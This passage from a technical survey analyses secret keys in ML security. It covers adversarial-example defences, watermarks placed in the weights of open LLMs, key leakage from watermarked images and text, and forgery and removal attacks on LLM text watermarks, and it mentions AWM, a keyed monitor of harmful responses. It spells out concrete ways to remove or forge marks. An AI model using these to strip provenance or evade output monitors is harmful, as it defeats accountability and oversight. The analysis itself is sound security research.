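Fresh randomness can still help if the attacker gets only one attempt, perhaps because a failure raises an alarm. If the classifier were fixed and fully public, the attacker could test images in advance and submit one that is certain to work.

Randomness may also help if the attacker can't repeat the same event and average the results. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) studies attackers who exploit a chip's power use while it runs a neural network. The researchers added a disturbance that follows a fixed, public rule, which reduced the accuracy of one of the attacker's models to 45.5%. Retraining that model on disturbed data raised its accuracy to 56.5%. The researchers therefore describe the fixed disturbance as obfuscation, and expect a fresh, secret one for each run to hold up better. The attacker would then have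 no fixed pattern to learn, although averaging might still work if the chip processed the same input many times.

### Several secret keys and a random choice among them

Two of the designers of block-wise scrambling responded to Rusu and colleagues with a defence that combines fixed keys with randomness. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), the defender starts with a public image classifier and retrains only its first and last layers, once for each of five keys. For each new image, the system picks a key at random, scrambles the image with it, and uses the layers trained for that key.

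The attacker in this study knows the method, the training data and the public network, but not the keys or the retrained layers. In the 2020 study, the attacker had all the weights. To train a substitute for the scrambling step, an attacker needs the layers that receive its output, which the new defence keeps secret. The defence therefore avoids Rusu and colleagues' attack, but the tests don't show whether it would still work if those layers leaked.

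On ImageNet, the public network labelled 80% of unaltered images correctly, and the version with five keys labelled 72% correctly. Attacks built on the public network reduced that network's accuracy to zero but left the defended version's at 65%. Attacks built on a copy that the attacker had retrained with a guessed key were again less effective, leaving the defended version's accuracy at 70%.

MaungMaung and colleagues also tested attackers who average gradients over several retrained copies. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with one copy and 14.8% with five. Each rate was measured on 1,000 images, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Attackers can train any number of copies, so a test with 50 or 100 would show whether the rate keeps rising. MaungMaung and colleagues call for more testing against adaptive attacks.

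The random choice protects less if the attacker can retry. An image that fools the system under only one of the five keys has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) returns to a single fixed secret. Its detector extracts features from each image with both an ordinary convolutional network and a transformation that depends on a secret string of bits. The attacker in its evaluation knows everything except the string. To allow for different ways of generating the string, the attacker considers several probabilities that a bit is 1 and weights them equally.

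This attacker benefits if the defender generates the key badly. A key made from 128 fair coin flips has 128 bits of uncertainty, but if each bit is 1 with a probability of 0.9, only about 60 bits remain, and an attacker who guesses mostly ones will get most of the key right. If the coin flips are fair, knowing how the defender generated the key doesn't help the attacker predict it, so an attack built on this knowledge can succeed only through weaknesses that many keys share.

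## Secret marks in the weights of released models

AWM's provider has to keep the fine-tuned weights private. A company that releases a model for download gives up that protection, but may still want to prove later that a competitor's model is a copy, or that a text came from its own model. To make this possible, it can hide a keyed mark in the weights before release. An attacker can then download the marked model and try to remove the mark without making the model worse.

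### Early marks in weights and activations

Uchida and colleagues published an influential early method in 2017. The owner of an image classifier averages the filters of one layer to get a vector of weights w, and draws a secret random matrix X. An extra term in the training loss pushes each entry of Xw above zero where the owner's message has a 1, and below zero where it has a 0. Anyone with X can later read the message from the signs of Xw. In 2018, Rouhani and colleagues introduced DeepSigns, which puts the message into activations instead of weights. The owner trains the model so that its average activations on secretly chosen inputs, multiplied by a secret matrix, give the message.

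The secret matrix in Uchida's method hides the message but not its presence. Wang and Kerschbaum showed in 2019 that embedding a message increases the spread of the weights in the marked layer. An attacker without the key could therefore notice the mark, estimate the message's length and overwrite the message with another.

### A key in the biases of the last layer

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a mark that the owner can read from either an LLM's weights or the text it generates. The last layer of an LLM gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Each score can include a bias, a constant that makes the token more or less likely in every context. The owner adds a random number to each of the n biases, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean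 0 and standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the key.

If w* is the list of original biases and c the list in a suspect model, the owner computes an inner product:

score = (c − w*) · Δ

The owner multiplies each bias's change by the key number for that bias and adds up the results to get the score. In an exact copy, the changes equal the key numbers, so the score is a sum of n squares that average ε², or about nε².

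Now suppose that someone also changes the biases by amounts of typical size s that have nothing to do with the key. Multiplied by the key numbers, these changes are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel and add only random noise with a standard deviation of εs√n. The ratio of signal to noise is

nε² / (εs√n) = (ε/s)√n

With 50,000 biases, the signal is 224 times the noise if the changes are as large as the mark, and still 45 times the noise if they are five times as large.

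Christ and colleagues' proof that unmarked models almost never pass this test contains a slip. They write that the squared length of the key grows with n², but a bound in the same preprint gives n. The calculation above doesn't use that step, so the test should still be reliable for models whose biases are fairly close to the original ones.

To check a text, the owner adds up the key numbers of the distinct tokens in it. Raising a bias by Δ multiplies the token's probability by about e^Δ, so a marked model uses tokens with positive key numbers more often. If many tokens are plausible at every step, each distinct token adds about ε² to the sum on average. For T distinct tokens, the signal is about Tε² and the noise is about ε√T, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about ε√T. With ε = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens, the ratio is 5, compared with 224 for checking the weights. The ratio is lower for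 real text, because often only one next token is plausible and the mark can't change it. In tests on OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, Christ and colleagues detected at least 80% of texts of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more.

### What the removal theorem assumes

To cancel the score, an attacker has to add a vector u to the biases such that u · Δ is about −nε². If the attacker doesn't know Δ, u · Δ is random with a standard deviation of ε times the length of u, so u must have a length of about εn to have a real chance of cancelling the score. The mark has a length of only about ε√n, so removing it takes a change about √n times as large as adding it.

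By the theorem, an attacker who removes the mark with more than a negligible probability must move the biases a distance of at least about εn/√(log n) from the originals. For 50,000 biases, that is about 57 times the length of the mark, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants.

One assumption is that, given the marked biases, the attacker's beliefs about the original biases form a Gaussian distribution centred on the marked ones, with standard deviation ε. This means the attacker has no other information about the original model.

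Another assumption, that distance from the original biases measures loss of quality, doesn't always hold. If an attacker adds the same large number to every bias, the distance becomes large, but softmax gives exactly the same probabilities. The detector for weights also rejects any model whose biases are too far from the marked ones, so it would miss this copy. The owner could prevent that by subtracting each list's average from its biases before comparing the lists.

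A separate theorem covers detection from text. It assumes that the attacker changes only the biases and enough of the text comes from steps where many tokens were plausible. Christ and colleagues argue informally that other changes to the model wouldn't help the attacker, but leave the proof to later work.

Their experiments used an attacker who adds random noise to the biases of the larger OPT-6.7B. When the noise was as strong as the mark and ε was at least 0.6, the owner still detected the mark in more than 80% of texts. With noise twice as strong and ε = 1, the owner still detected it in at least half of the texts, and another LLM rated their quality 0 out of 100, compared with 60 for unmarked text. This attacker is weak, though, because it uses no information about the original model or about ordinary text.

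### Subtracting the original

The mark fails completely against someone who has both the original and the released biases, because subtracting one set from the other gives the key. If three original biases are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05, and the released ones are 0.27, −0.18 and 0.09, the key is 0.07, −0.08 and 0.04. The attacker can then also forge the mark, for example by writing a text with many tokens whose key numbers are positive.

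For most current LLMs, an attacker can find and remove a mark stored in the last layer's biases without a copy of the original model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so the owner has to add them to carry the mark. Missing biases are equivalent to zeros, which means the added values are the key itself. Anyone with the weights can read these values or delete them.

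A company that downloads a public model, adds a mark of this kind and releases the result therefore gets no protection. If the company first fine-tunes the model in private, subtracting the public weights gives the key plus the changes from fine-tuning, which is only an estimate of the key. But the attacker may not need a better estimate, because if fine-tuning changed the marked layer only a little, restoring the public version of that layer removes the mark with little loss of quality.

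Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) say that *OpenStamp*, a newer scheme for marking the last layer, doesn't apply to models whose original weights are already public. The original weights are in effect a second secret, and the owner can't replace them as easily as a key. If the owner releases the same model again with a new key, anyone can subtract one release from the other to get the difference between the two keys. Adding that difference to a similar unmarked model makes it score about as high under the new key as a real copy.

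### GaussMark

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds noise to a model's existing weights, so there is no extra part to delete. The owner adds a small random number from a Gaussian distribution to every weight in one inner layer, and the list of these numbers, ξ, is the key.

To test a text, the owner uses the original model to compute a gradient g, which shows how to change the layer's weights to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, g should point slightly towards ξ. The test statistic is

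ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ × length of g)

where σ is the standard deviation of the key numbers. Because the length of ξ is close to σ√d for a layer with d weights, ψ is approximately the cosine between ξ and g multiplied by √d. AWM also compares a vector with a random direction, but GaussMark can work with far smaller cosines. In a layer of 50 million weights, a cosine of 0.00033 is enough to flag a text at a false-positive rate of 1%.

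Block and colleagues prove that ψ follows a standard normal distribution for any text written independently of the key. An owner who flags texts with ψ above 2.33 therefore has a false-positive rate of 1%, whether the unmarked texts come from people or from other models. However, this rate is an average over all the keys the owner might have drawn. If many human texts have similar gradients, the rate for an unlucky key could be considerably higher, so the owner should test the chosen key on ordinary text.

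GaussMark has little effect on the model's abilities. On the GSM8K word problems, where AWM lowered scores by seven percentage points, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.1% with GaussMark and 63.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other models scored slightly higher with the mark. But an attacker who has the original layer can also find this key by subtracting that layer from the marked one.

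### Marks in the order of neurons

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's outputs. An owner can therefore mark each customer's copy by putting its neurons in a different secret order. To read the mark, the owner matches the neurons in a suspect model with those in the original. Fine-tuning changes the weights but doesn't reorder the neurons, so the matching should still work unless the weights change a great deal.

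An attacker can shuffle the neurons again, which costs no quality and doesn't require knowing the secret order. Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, respond by storing the customer's identifier with redundancy. A Reed–Solomon code, a standard method for correcting errors in transmitted data, turns an identifier of k symbols into a longer string of n symbols. Each symbol determines the order in one part of the model. The owner can recover the identifier as long as

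2E + S ≤ n − k

where E is the number of wrong symbols and S the number that the owner can tell are unreadable. The small model Llama-3.2-1B has up to 33 parts that the owner can reorder. With an identifier of three symbols, the owner could recover it despite 15 wrong symbols or 30 unreadable ones. A random shuffle would nearly always produce an order that stands for no symbol, so the owner would recognise it as unreadable.

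But an attacker can shuffle all 33 parts almost as easily as one, which destroys the identifier. The owner can then no longer show which customer leaked the model. They would still have good evidence of copying, because the neurons of an independently trained model wouldn't match the original's so closely.

Luan and colleagues report that, on six LLMs, the scheme resisted removal, forgery and common modifications with minimal effect on performance. They assume an attacker who knows the method but doesn't have the original model. An attacker who had the original could match the neurons as the owner does and restore their original order. The owner also needs the suspect model's weights to read the mark, so the scheme doesn't help against someone who offers a stolen model only through a chat service.

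### Why ordinary fine-tuning removes a secret mark

People who download open models often modify them for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely to save memory, pruning sets some of them to zero, and merging blends the weights of two models. Many users also fine-tune, often with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

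Gloaguen and colleagues applied such changes to marked versions of Llama-2-7B. For fine-tuning, they used OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The table shows the share of texts that the owner detected at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Change to the model | Marked biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | – | 91–97% |
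| Equal merge with the original | 93% | 68% |
| Merge weighted heavily towards the original | 35% | 10% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, 500 steps | 94% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning, 500 steps | 24% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning, 2,500 steps | 23% | 29% |

Each figure is based on 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little. The merges are a severe test, since someone who has the unmarked original could use it instead. People usually merge models from the same family, which would normally all descend from the marked version.

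An attacker can remove the mark by fine-tuning, without the original model or the key, and the bias scheme shows why this works. When a model trains on a text, the gradient for a token's bias is the difference between how often the token occurs and how often the model predicts it. Raising the bias of a fairly rare token by 0.5 makes the model predict it about 1.65 times as often. If the original model's predictions were about right, ordinary text contains the token less often than the marked model predicts, so training lowers the bias again. Ordinary text therefore gives the attacker information about the original biases that the removal theorem assumes the attacker lacks.

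Christ and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can stop an attacker who knows enough about good text to train a new model, but the fine-tuning results suggest that an attacker needs much less knowledge. The mark also fades fastest on the kind of text used for fine-tuning. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead, GaussMark still detected 66% of general texts after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning, but detection on mathematical text fell much further.

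A small model trained to imitate an LLM with the green-list watermark kept the mark longer when it was trained on about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the owner detected the mark in 91% to 96% of its general texts, compared with 66% for the shorter training. Fine-tuning on web pages still weakened the mark considerably, and training a large model this way would be expensive.

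### OpenStamp and an independent test

OpenStamp seems to have the strongest published results of 2026. It builds the green-list watermark into the matrix that converts the last hidden state into token scores. The owner adds a matrix that maps the hidden state to a mixture of secret green lists and raises the scores of the tokens on them. Contexts with similar meanings get similar mixtures, so the mark often survives rewording. To test a text, the owner compares how likely its tokens are under the marked model and under the original model.

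Bakshi and colleagues tested the marks on Llama-2-7B, using 200-token texts and a 1% false-positive rate. OpenStamp detected 99.9% of texts. At similar text quality, the bias scheme detected about 87% and GaussMark 45% to 55%. After another LLM paraphrased the texts, OpenStamp detected 91%, the bias scheme 72% and GaussMark 55%. All the marks faded during fine-tuning on web pages, but OpenStamp's faded most slowly. After fine-tuning on a set of instructions and answers, OpenStamp still detected every news-style text but only 70% of answers to instructions, about the same as the bias scheme.

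Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested OpenStamp independently in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. They flagged a text if the marked model was at least 100 times as likely to write it as the original model. For texts written by the original model, this ratio averages exactly 1, so at most 1% of them can reach 100. This 1% limit doesn't cover texts by people or other models. The table shows how many marked texts they detected.

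| Change to the model | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Pruning 30% of the weights | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, 500 steps | 28.8% | 11.6% |

These texts had only 64 tokens, which makes detection harder than in the tests by Bakshi and colleagues. The threshold was also strict, with no false positives among 500 texts from each original model. Even after fine-tuning, a marked text usually scored higher than an unmarked one, with an AUROC of 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral, so a lower threshold would have caught more marked texts. But the attack needed only about two million tokens of web text. The marked matrix stayed unchanged while the rest of the model learned to compensate for it.

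Shekhar and colleagues also calculated how large a change to the token scores would halve the average evidence for the mark. If the attacker knew which tokens to favour, a gap of about 0.44 between the most raised and the most lowered score would be enough on Llama. Pruning produced an average gap of 7.9, about 18 times as large, yet detection fell by only four percentage points. The key protected the mark because pruning changes the scores without regard to the secret lists. Fine-tuning produced a gap of 10.4, not much more than pruning, but it favoured tokens that ordinary text contains, which partly reversed the mark.

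They also derived an upper limit on the share of marked texts the owner would miss after each change. The limit was 100% in every case, even for the unmodified models, so it doesn't rule out the owner missing every marked text.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging (2026)* introduces a mark designed to survive merging, and tests it with several fine-tuned models and repeated merges. *WoE Wrote It? (2026)* marks mixture-of-experts LLMs, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks called experts. The owner marks secretly chosen experts. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on OpenWebText, the owner still detected 60% and 66% of texts from two such models at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 37% to 39% for a variant of GaussMark. Detection fell mostly in the first 500 steps, then levelled off.

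## What watermarked images and text reveal about the key

A provider that keeps its model's weights private still gives users images or text, and every marked item can reveal something about the key. Cayre and colleagues therefore measure a scheme's security by the number of marked items an attacker needs to estimate the key accurately. That number depends on what else the attacker knows, and they distinguish three cases:

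- Marked items only: the attacker has a collection of items marked with the same key.
- Known messages: the attacker also knows the message hidden in each item, such as the name of the author.
- Known originals: the attacker also has the unmarked version of each item.

Someone who has the original doesn't need to attack the marked copy, but can compare the two to learn the key and then attack other items. In one such attack, subtracting a model's original biases from the marked ones revealed the whole key from a single pair.

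Cayre and colleagues work out the numbers for a simple scheme. A program extracts a string of bits from an image and overwrites some of them with a message. The key determines which positions it overwrites, and in what order. For 512 bits and a 64-bit message, the results are:

| What the attacker has | Items needed | What the attacker can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Marked items only | No number is enough | Nothing |
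| Marked items and messages | About 9 | Read, remove and forge messages |
| Marked items and originals | About 6 | Remove messages |

An attacker who knows the messages can rule out positions. A wrong position matches a message bit half the time, so each new item eliminates about half of the remaining wrong positions. An attacker with the originals can see which bits the program changed, and from six items can find about 63 of the 64 positions but not their order. That attacker can destroy a message but can't read or replace it.

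An attacker who has only watermarked items can learn something about the key unless the messages in them vary at random. If every item contains the same message, such as one customer's serial number, the bits at the secret positions never change, so the attacker can identify those positions.

### Averaging a fixed mark

Many watermarks add a faint pattern instead of overwriting bits. Suppose that each marked item is

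y = x + γu

where u is a secret direction of length one, γ is the strength of the mark, and x is the original content. For simplicity, let x consist of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the attacker averages n marked items, the mark γu stays the same, while the content shrinks to random noise with a standard deviation of 1/√n per coordinate. In d dimensions, this noise has a length of about √(d/n) and is nearly perpendicular to u. The cosine between the average and the key direction is therefore about

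γ / √(γ² + d/n)

For γ = 5 and d = 3,584, the size of the hidden states in the AWM tests, this gives:

| Marked items averaged | Cosine with the key direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

A single item looks almost unmarked to someone without the key. The owner, who knows u, computes the inner product of y and u, which averages 5 for marked items and 0 for unmarked ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The owner can therefore recognise nearly every marked item at a 1% false-positive rate.

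The formula also shows why a key's effective length depends on what the attacker has seen. If a cosine of 0.4 is enough for an attack, as it was for removing spread-spectrum marks, an attacker who guesses blindly faces an effective key length of more than 450 bits, provided the seed is that long, but one with about 27 marked items can reach that cosine by averaging them. In *Are 128 Bits Long Keys Possible in Watermarking?*, Bas and Furon list three influences on key length: the adversary's observations, the scheme's robustness, and its embedding and decoding functions. Robustness matters because a stronger mark leaks faster, so doubling γ to 10 reduces the 27 items to about 7.

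Real images, unlike pure noise around zero, share features such as bright skies at the top, which would remain in the average. An attacker can correct for this by also averaging unmarked images and subtracting the result, but this makes the estimate less accurate. With 100 images of each kind, the cosine in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.51.

A scheme can also hide a message bit by adding the pattern for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. If the bits are random, the marks then cancel in the average. An attacker who knows the messages can undo the sign changes before averaging. Without the messages, the attacker can use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a collection of vectors varies most. The marks still lie along a single line, so the items vary more along that line than along any other. By a standard result on large random matrices, PCA on 100 items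 would give a cosine of about 0.62, almost as good as averaging with known messages. The attacker would still not know which sign stands for 1.

### Why AWM doesn't give outsiders these samples

AWM marks hidden states, which stay on the provider's computers, so an outsider sees only the text. The outsider can run that text through the public base model to get hidden states, but the provider never trained that model with the key, so its hidden states contain no added shift along the key direction.

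Fine-tuning slightly changes the model's word probabilities, so the text may still carry a trace of the key. Nobody seems to have measured how much an attacker could learn from this, and an attacker who collected harmful responses as samples would risk being detected.

A provider can't keep watermarked text and images private in this way, because the watermarks are useful only if they are in the content it releases.

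### Encrypting the message doesn't hide the mark

Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, start from random numbers and turn them into a picture step by step. Some watermarks choose these starting numbers so that they contain a message. The detector reads the message by running the process backwards to recover the starting numbers approximately. Gaussian Shading encrypts a message and uses the resulting bits to decide whether each starting number is positive or negative, so the pattern of signs looks random to anyone without the key.

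*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) shows that this doesn't prevent forgery. Suppose a provider puts a user's identifier into all of that user's pictures, and an attacker wants to frame the user. The attacker takes one of the pictures and recovers its starting numbers with the public method. The attacker then draws new random numbers with the same signs and generates a different picture from them. The provider's detector decrypts the signs and attributes the new picture to the victim, although the attacker doesn't know the key or the identifier.

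Encryption hides the message's meaning, but the attacker only needs to copy the encrypted bits. To prevent copying, a scheme also has to hide where and how the content carries those bits, which Gesny and Giboulot call the carrier.

The starting numbers aren't recovered exactly. On Sana, one of the image models tested, the recovered numbers contained noise with a variance of 0.21, compared with 1 for the numbers themselves. At that noise level, about 14% of the signs would be wrong. But the detector has to tolerate such errors, and the attacker can correct many of them by comparing several of the victim's pictures.

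Gesny and Giboulot propose a security ratio to compare schemes. If an attacker needs at least N marked items to estimate the key better than by guessing, and each item contains L starting numbers, the ratio is

η = N / L

An attacker needs only one picture to estimate the key for Gaussian Shading, so its ratio is 1/L. On Sana, which uses 8,192 starting numbers, the ratio is about 0.0001. An infinite ratio means that no number of items is enough. Dividing by L makes models of different sizes comparable, but each ratio applies to one method of estimating the key, and a better method could lower it.

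Their own scheme, SSB, multiplies the starting numbers by a secret matrix before reading the bits. An attacker who sees the numbers then doesn't know which combinations of them matter. PCA could still find those combinations if their values had an unusual distribution. For example, in a scheme that reads bits from signs, fixing a bit keeps a value on one side of zero, which reduces its variance from 1 to about 0.36.

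SSB can avoid this by using alternating stripes instead of signs. In one setting, values from 0 to 1.6 stand for 1, values from 1.6 to 3.2 stand for 0, and so on in both directions. The program puts each value in the middle of a suitable stripe. The values are then spread over both sides of zero, and their variance is almost exactly 1, the same as for unmarked numbers. This leaves no difference in variance for PCA to detect, and the ratio against it is infinite.

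An attacker could also average the starting numbers of one user's pictures. If all the pictures contain the same bits, the average should approach a fixed pattern, because at this setting the values that stand for 1 average about 0.46 instead of 0, and those that stand for 0 average about −0.46. The pattern wouldn't reveal the secret matrix, but it might be enough to imitate that user.

### Adding a key to neural image watermarks

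Companies more often mark images after generating them. One neural network adds the mark and another reads it, as in Meta's PixelSeal and VideoSeal and Adobe's TrustMark. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) point out in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* that these systems have no secret key, so anyone who has the networks can read and write marks.

Keeping part of the reader secret would help little. Suppose the owner publishes everything except the last layer, which turns a vector of L numbers into message bits by a linear formula. An attacker can mark L + 1 images with chosen messages, run them through the public part of the reader, and solve the resulting linear equations for the missing layer. This is a known-message attack in which the attacker can also make the marked images, because the program that adds the mark needs no key.

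Their new system, SNW, uses a secret matrix to add and read the mark. It divides the mark's energy between the directions the matrix selects and random filler in the other directions. More filler makes the key harder to estimate but leaves less room for the message. They report perfect security against PCA and a maximum capacity of 656 bits, compared with 256 for the best existing system with the same network architecture.

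An attacker could copy a victim's mark without estimating the key, by slightly changing an image so that the reading network responds to it as it does to the victim's marked image. The secret matrix doesn't prevent this. Gesny and Giboulot treat it as a separate problem of adversarial robustness, which SNW isn't designed to solve. A provider worried about false accusations would need to prevent both key estimation and this kind of copying.

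### Several keys make copying harder and removal easier

Estimating a text watermark's key means learning which tokens it makes more likely. An attacker collects marked text, compares its token frequencies with those of ordinary text, and writes new text using the tokens that appear unusually often. If the provider switches among several keys, the collected text contains a mixture of patterns, and these tokens stand out less.

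*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how the number of keys affects forgery of the green-list watermark in Llama-2-7B. The attacker collected 2.2 million tokens. With one key, 91% of forgeries passed the detector, compared with 13% with three keys and almost none with more than seven.

But using several keys also lets an attacker average the mark away. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and a key that favours one of them raises its probability to 88%. With a single key, an attacker who repeats the same prompt sees this 88% every time and can't tell it from the model's real preference. With many random keys, about half favour each word, and the average returns to 50%. The attacker can then choose words according to the averaged probabilities, which gives text of the original quality with hardly any mark.

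This attack removed the mark 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with more than seven. The rates for both attacks are based on thresholds that give at most one false positive in a thousand. Neither risk was therefore negligible with three keys, and Pang and colleagues found no easy compromise. They recommend limiting how many queries each user can make, because both attacks need many.

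They also describe a forgery that doesn't require knowing the key. An attacker takes a genuine watermarked text and changes a few words to make it false. When they used GPT-4 to make such edits, 94% of the texts still passed the detector, and most of those they checked by hand were fluent and wrong. Using more keys doesn't prevent this, because a watermark that survives small edits will also survive small edits that reverse the meaning.

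### Accepting only one key at a time

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as the AWM study, changes how the detector uses several keys. The provider draws one of r keys at random for each response. The detector tests all r and accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one matches. An attacker who learns from texts marked with different keys tends to reproduce several patterns at once, which lets the detector identify the forgery.

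They prove a limit for attackers who can't sort the collected texts by key. If a forgery triggers each key with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it triggers exactly one is

r p (1 − p)^(r−1)

The attacker's best choice is p = 1/r, which gives a maximum success rate of (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). This is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, no matter how many texts the attacker has collected. Adding more keys never lowers the limit below about 37%, so the proof rules out reliable forgery but not frequent forgery.

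The measured rates were below the limit. With four keys, the share of attempts that produced harmful text accepted as genuine fell from 64–87% to 15–26% when the attacker learned token frequencies. When the attacker instead trained a model on the marked text, the share fell from 82% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and from 74% to 1% on another. In a small test with images, it fell from 100% to 2%.

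Much of the improvement comes from requiring exactly one match. On a larger model with four keys, 51% of attempts succeeded when the detector accepted any match, and 21% when it required exactly one. The 51% is far above the 13% that Pang and colleagues found with only three keys. One likely reason is that this attacker collected up to eight million tokens, nearly four times as many, and faced a less strict threshold. If so, mixing keys alone protects less as the attacker gathers more text.

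The limit holds only if the attacker can't sort texts by key, and some attackers could. When the researchers gave an attacker labelled examples, a classifier learned to recognise the key with 92% accuracy, and forgeries succeeded 65% of the time. Without labels, an attacker who grouped similar texts succeeded 62% of the time against Unigram, a version of the green-list watermark with one fixed list per key. That is well above the 42% limit, so the limit's assumptions don't hold for this attacker. Against a version whose lists change with the context, the best success rate without labels was 45%.

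Randomised key selection has little downside when nobody attacks. The detector missed 3% of genuinely watermarked texts with four keys and none with one. Randomising the key also didn't change how well the watermark survived paraphrasing. But the tests don't cover the removal attack by Pang and colleagues, which relies on getting outputs for the same prompt under different keys. Drawing a new key for every query provides these. A provider could instead make the key depend on the prompt, so that repeating a prompt always gives the same key, but an attacker might get round this by rewording the prompt slightly each time.

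### Attackers who choose between removal and forgery

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all explained how their text watermarks work. The paper's attacker reads such an explanation, works out whether the watermark is easier to forge or to remove, and tries the easier option.

How much marked text reveals about the key depends mostly on how often the secret preference for certain tokens changes. If it never changes, every marked text is a sample of the same pattern, as in the averaging example. If it depends on the last few tokens, the same context hardly ever recurs, so the attacker has almost nothing to average. But changing any of those tokens also changes the list of preferred tokens that the detector looks up, so a paraphrase removes most of the mark.

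The table shows results for text from OPT-1.3B. A forgery succeeds if it passes a detector with a 5% false-positive rate. The last column shows the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that the most damaging edit removed.

| Watermark | What the preference depends on | Forgeries accepted | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing | 100% | 15% |
| KGW-1 | Previous token | 94% | 37% |
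| SIR | Meaning of the text so far | 87% | 25% |
| KGW-4 | Previous few tokens | 5% | 93% |
| SynthID (Google) | Previous few tokens | 6% | 66% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |

KeyedLex, their own design, has four secret green lists and chooses one for each sentence based on the mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes in the previous sentence. Paraphrasing changes this mix less often than it changes the words. The detector also tries all four lists on every sentence, so it can find the mark even if an edit has changed the previous sentence.

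Only the contents of KeyedLex's lists are secret, and knowing the rest of the scheme helped forgers little. An attacker who had to guess how KeyedLex groups sentences succeeded 30% of the time, and one who knew the exact grouping succeeded 33% of the time. Even with the secret lists, which are the whole key, an attacker succeeded only 56% of the time. A better forger might raise all three figures.

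KeyedLex also resisted averaging over keys better than a version that chose lists by the words of the previous sentence. After the attacker reworded that sentence many times to reach other lists, the detector still found the KeyedLex mark in 59% of texts, compared with 27% for the other version.

Carmona and colleagues score each watermark by the worse of its two results, and KeyedLex has the best score. This method compares a share of accepted forgeries with a share of lost signal, which are different scales, and assumes that both failures matter equally. A provider mainly worried about false accusations would do better with SynthID, because fewer forgeries are accepted. The difference was larger on another model, Mistral-7B, with 56% of forgeries accepted for KeyedLex and 9% for SynthID. KeyedLex is also harder to detect even without an attack: at a 1% false-positive rate, the detector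 found 87.5% of its texts and all of SynthID's.

### What changing the key gains and costs

Key rotation means replacing the key from time to time, which limits how many items watermarked with each key an attacker can collect. In the averaging example, a provider that changed the key after every 10 items would hold the attacker's cosine at about 0.26. But the right interval depends on the best known attack, and a better one would shorten it.

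Rotating keys protects against forgery only if the provider eventually stops accepting old ones. Otherwise an attacker can keep collecting samples watermarked with an old key, forge its watermark, and present the result as old content. If the provider retires old keys, it can no longer recognise genuine items watermarked with them.

Keeping the old keys also makes detection less sensitive. Suppose a provider changes its green-list key every month and wants to recognise three years of text. The detector has to test 36 keys, so to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, each test can have a rate of only about 0.03%. For a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, this raises the threshold from 117 green tokens to 125. Lightly marked or heavily edited texts with 117 to 124 green tokens then go undetected.

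How often the key changes affects how an attacker can remove the watermark. If the key changes monthly, an estimate of last month's key is useless for removing this month's marks, but an attacker who sends all the queries in one afternoon still sees only one key. If the key changes with every query, the same attacker can average over keys and recover the unmarked probabilities.

Key rotation is harder to combine with tracing content to a user. Gesny and Giboulot assume that the provider can't change its key, because a picture doesn't show which key to use and decoding with a wrong key still produces a message. A provider could add a check that recognises valid messages and then try every key, but this would again raise the risk of false matches, and each one would wrongly link a particular person to the content.

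A monitor like AWM doesn't need old keys, because it checks each response as the LLM writes it, but each key change means retraining the model. Since outsiders don't receive the hidden states, changing the key would do little to limit leakage through outputs. It would help more after a suspected leak by staff, or against prompts that attackers have already found to evade the current key. Some of those prompts would still work, as the AWM tests with mismatched keys showed.

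## What a detector's answers reveal about the key

Most of the attackers described so far never saw the deployed detector's verdicts. When attackers can see those verdicts, even a very long key may give little protection. In the clearest example, from computer networks, attackers recovered a detector's key only by sending it messages and watching how it reacted.

### KIDS, an intrusion detector with a secret key

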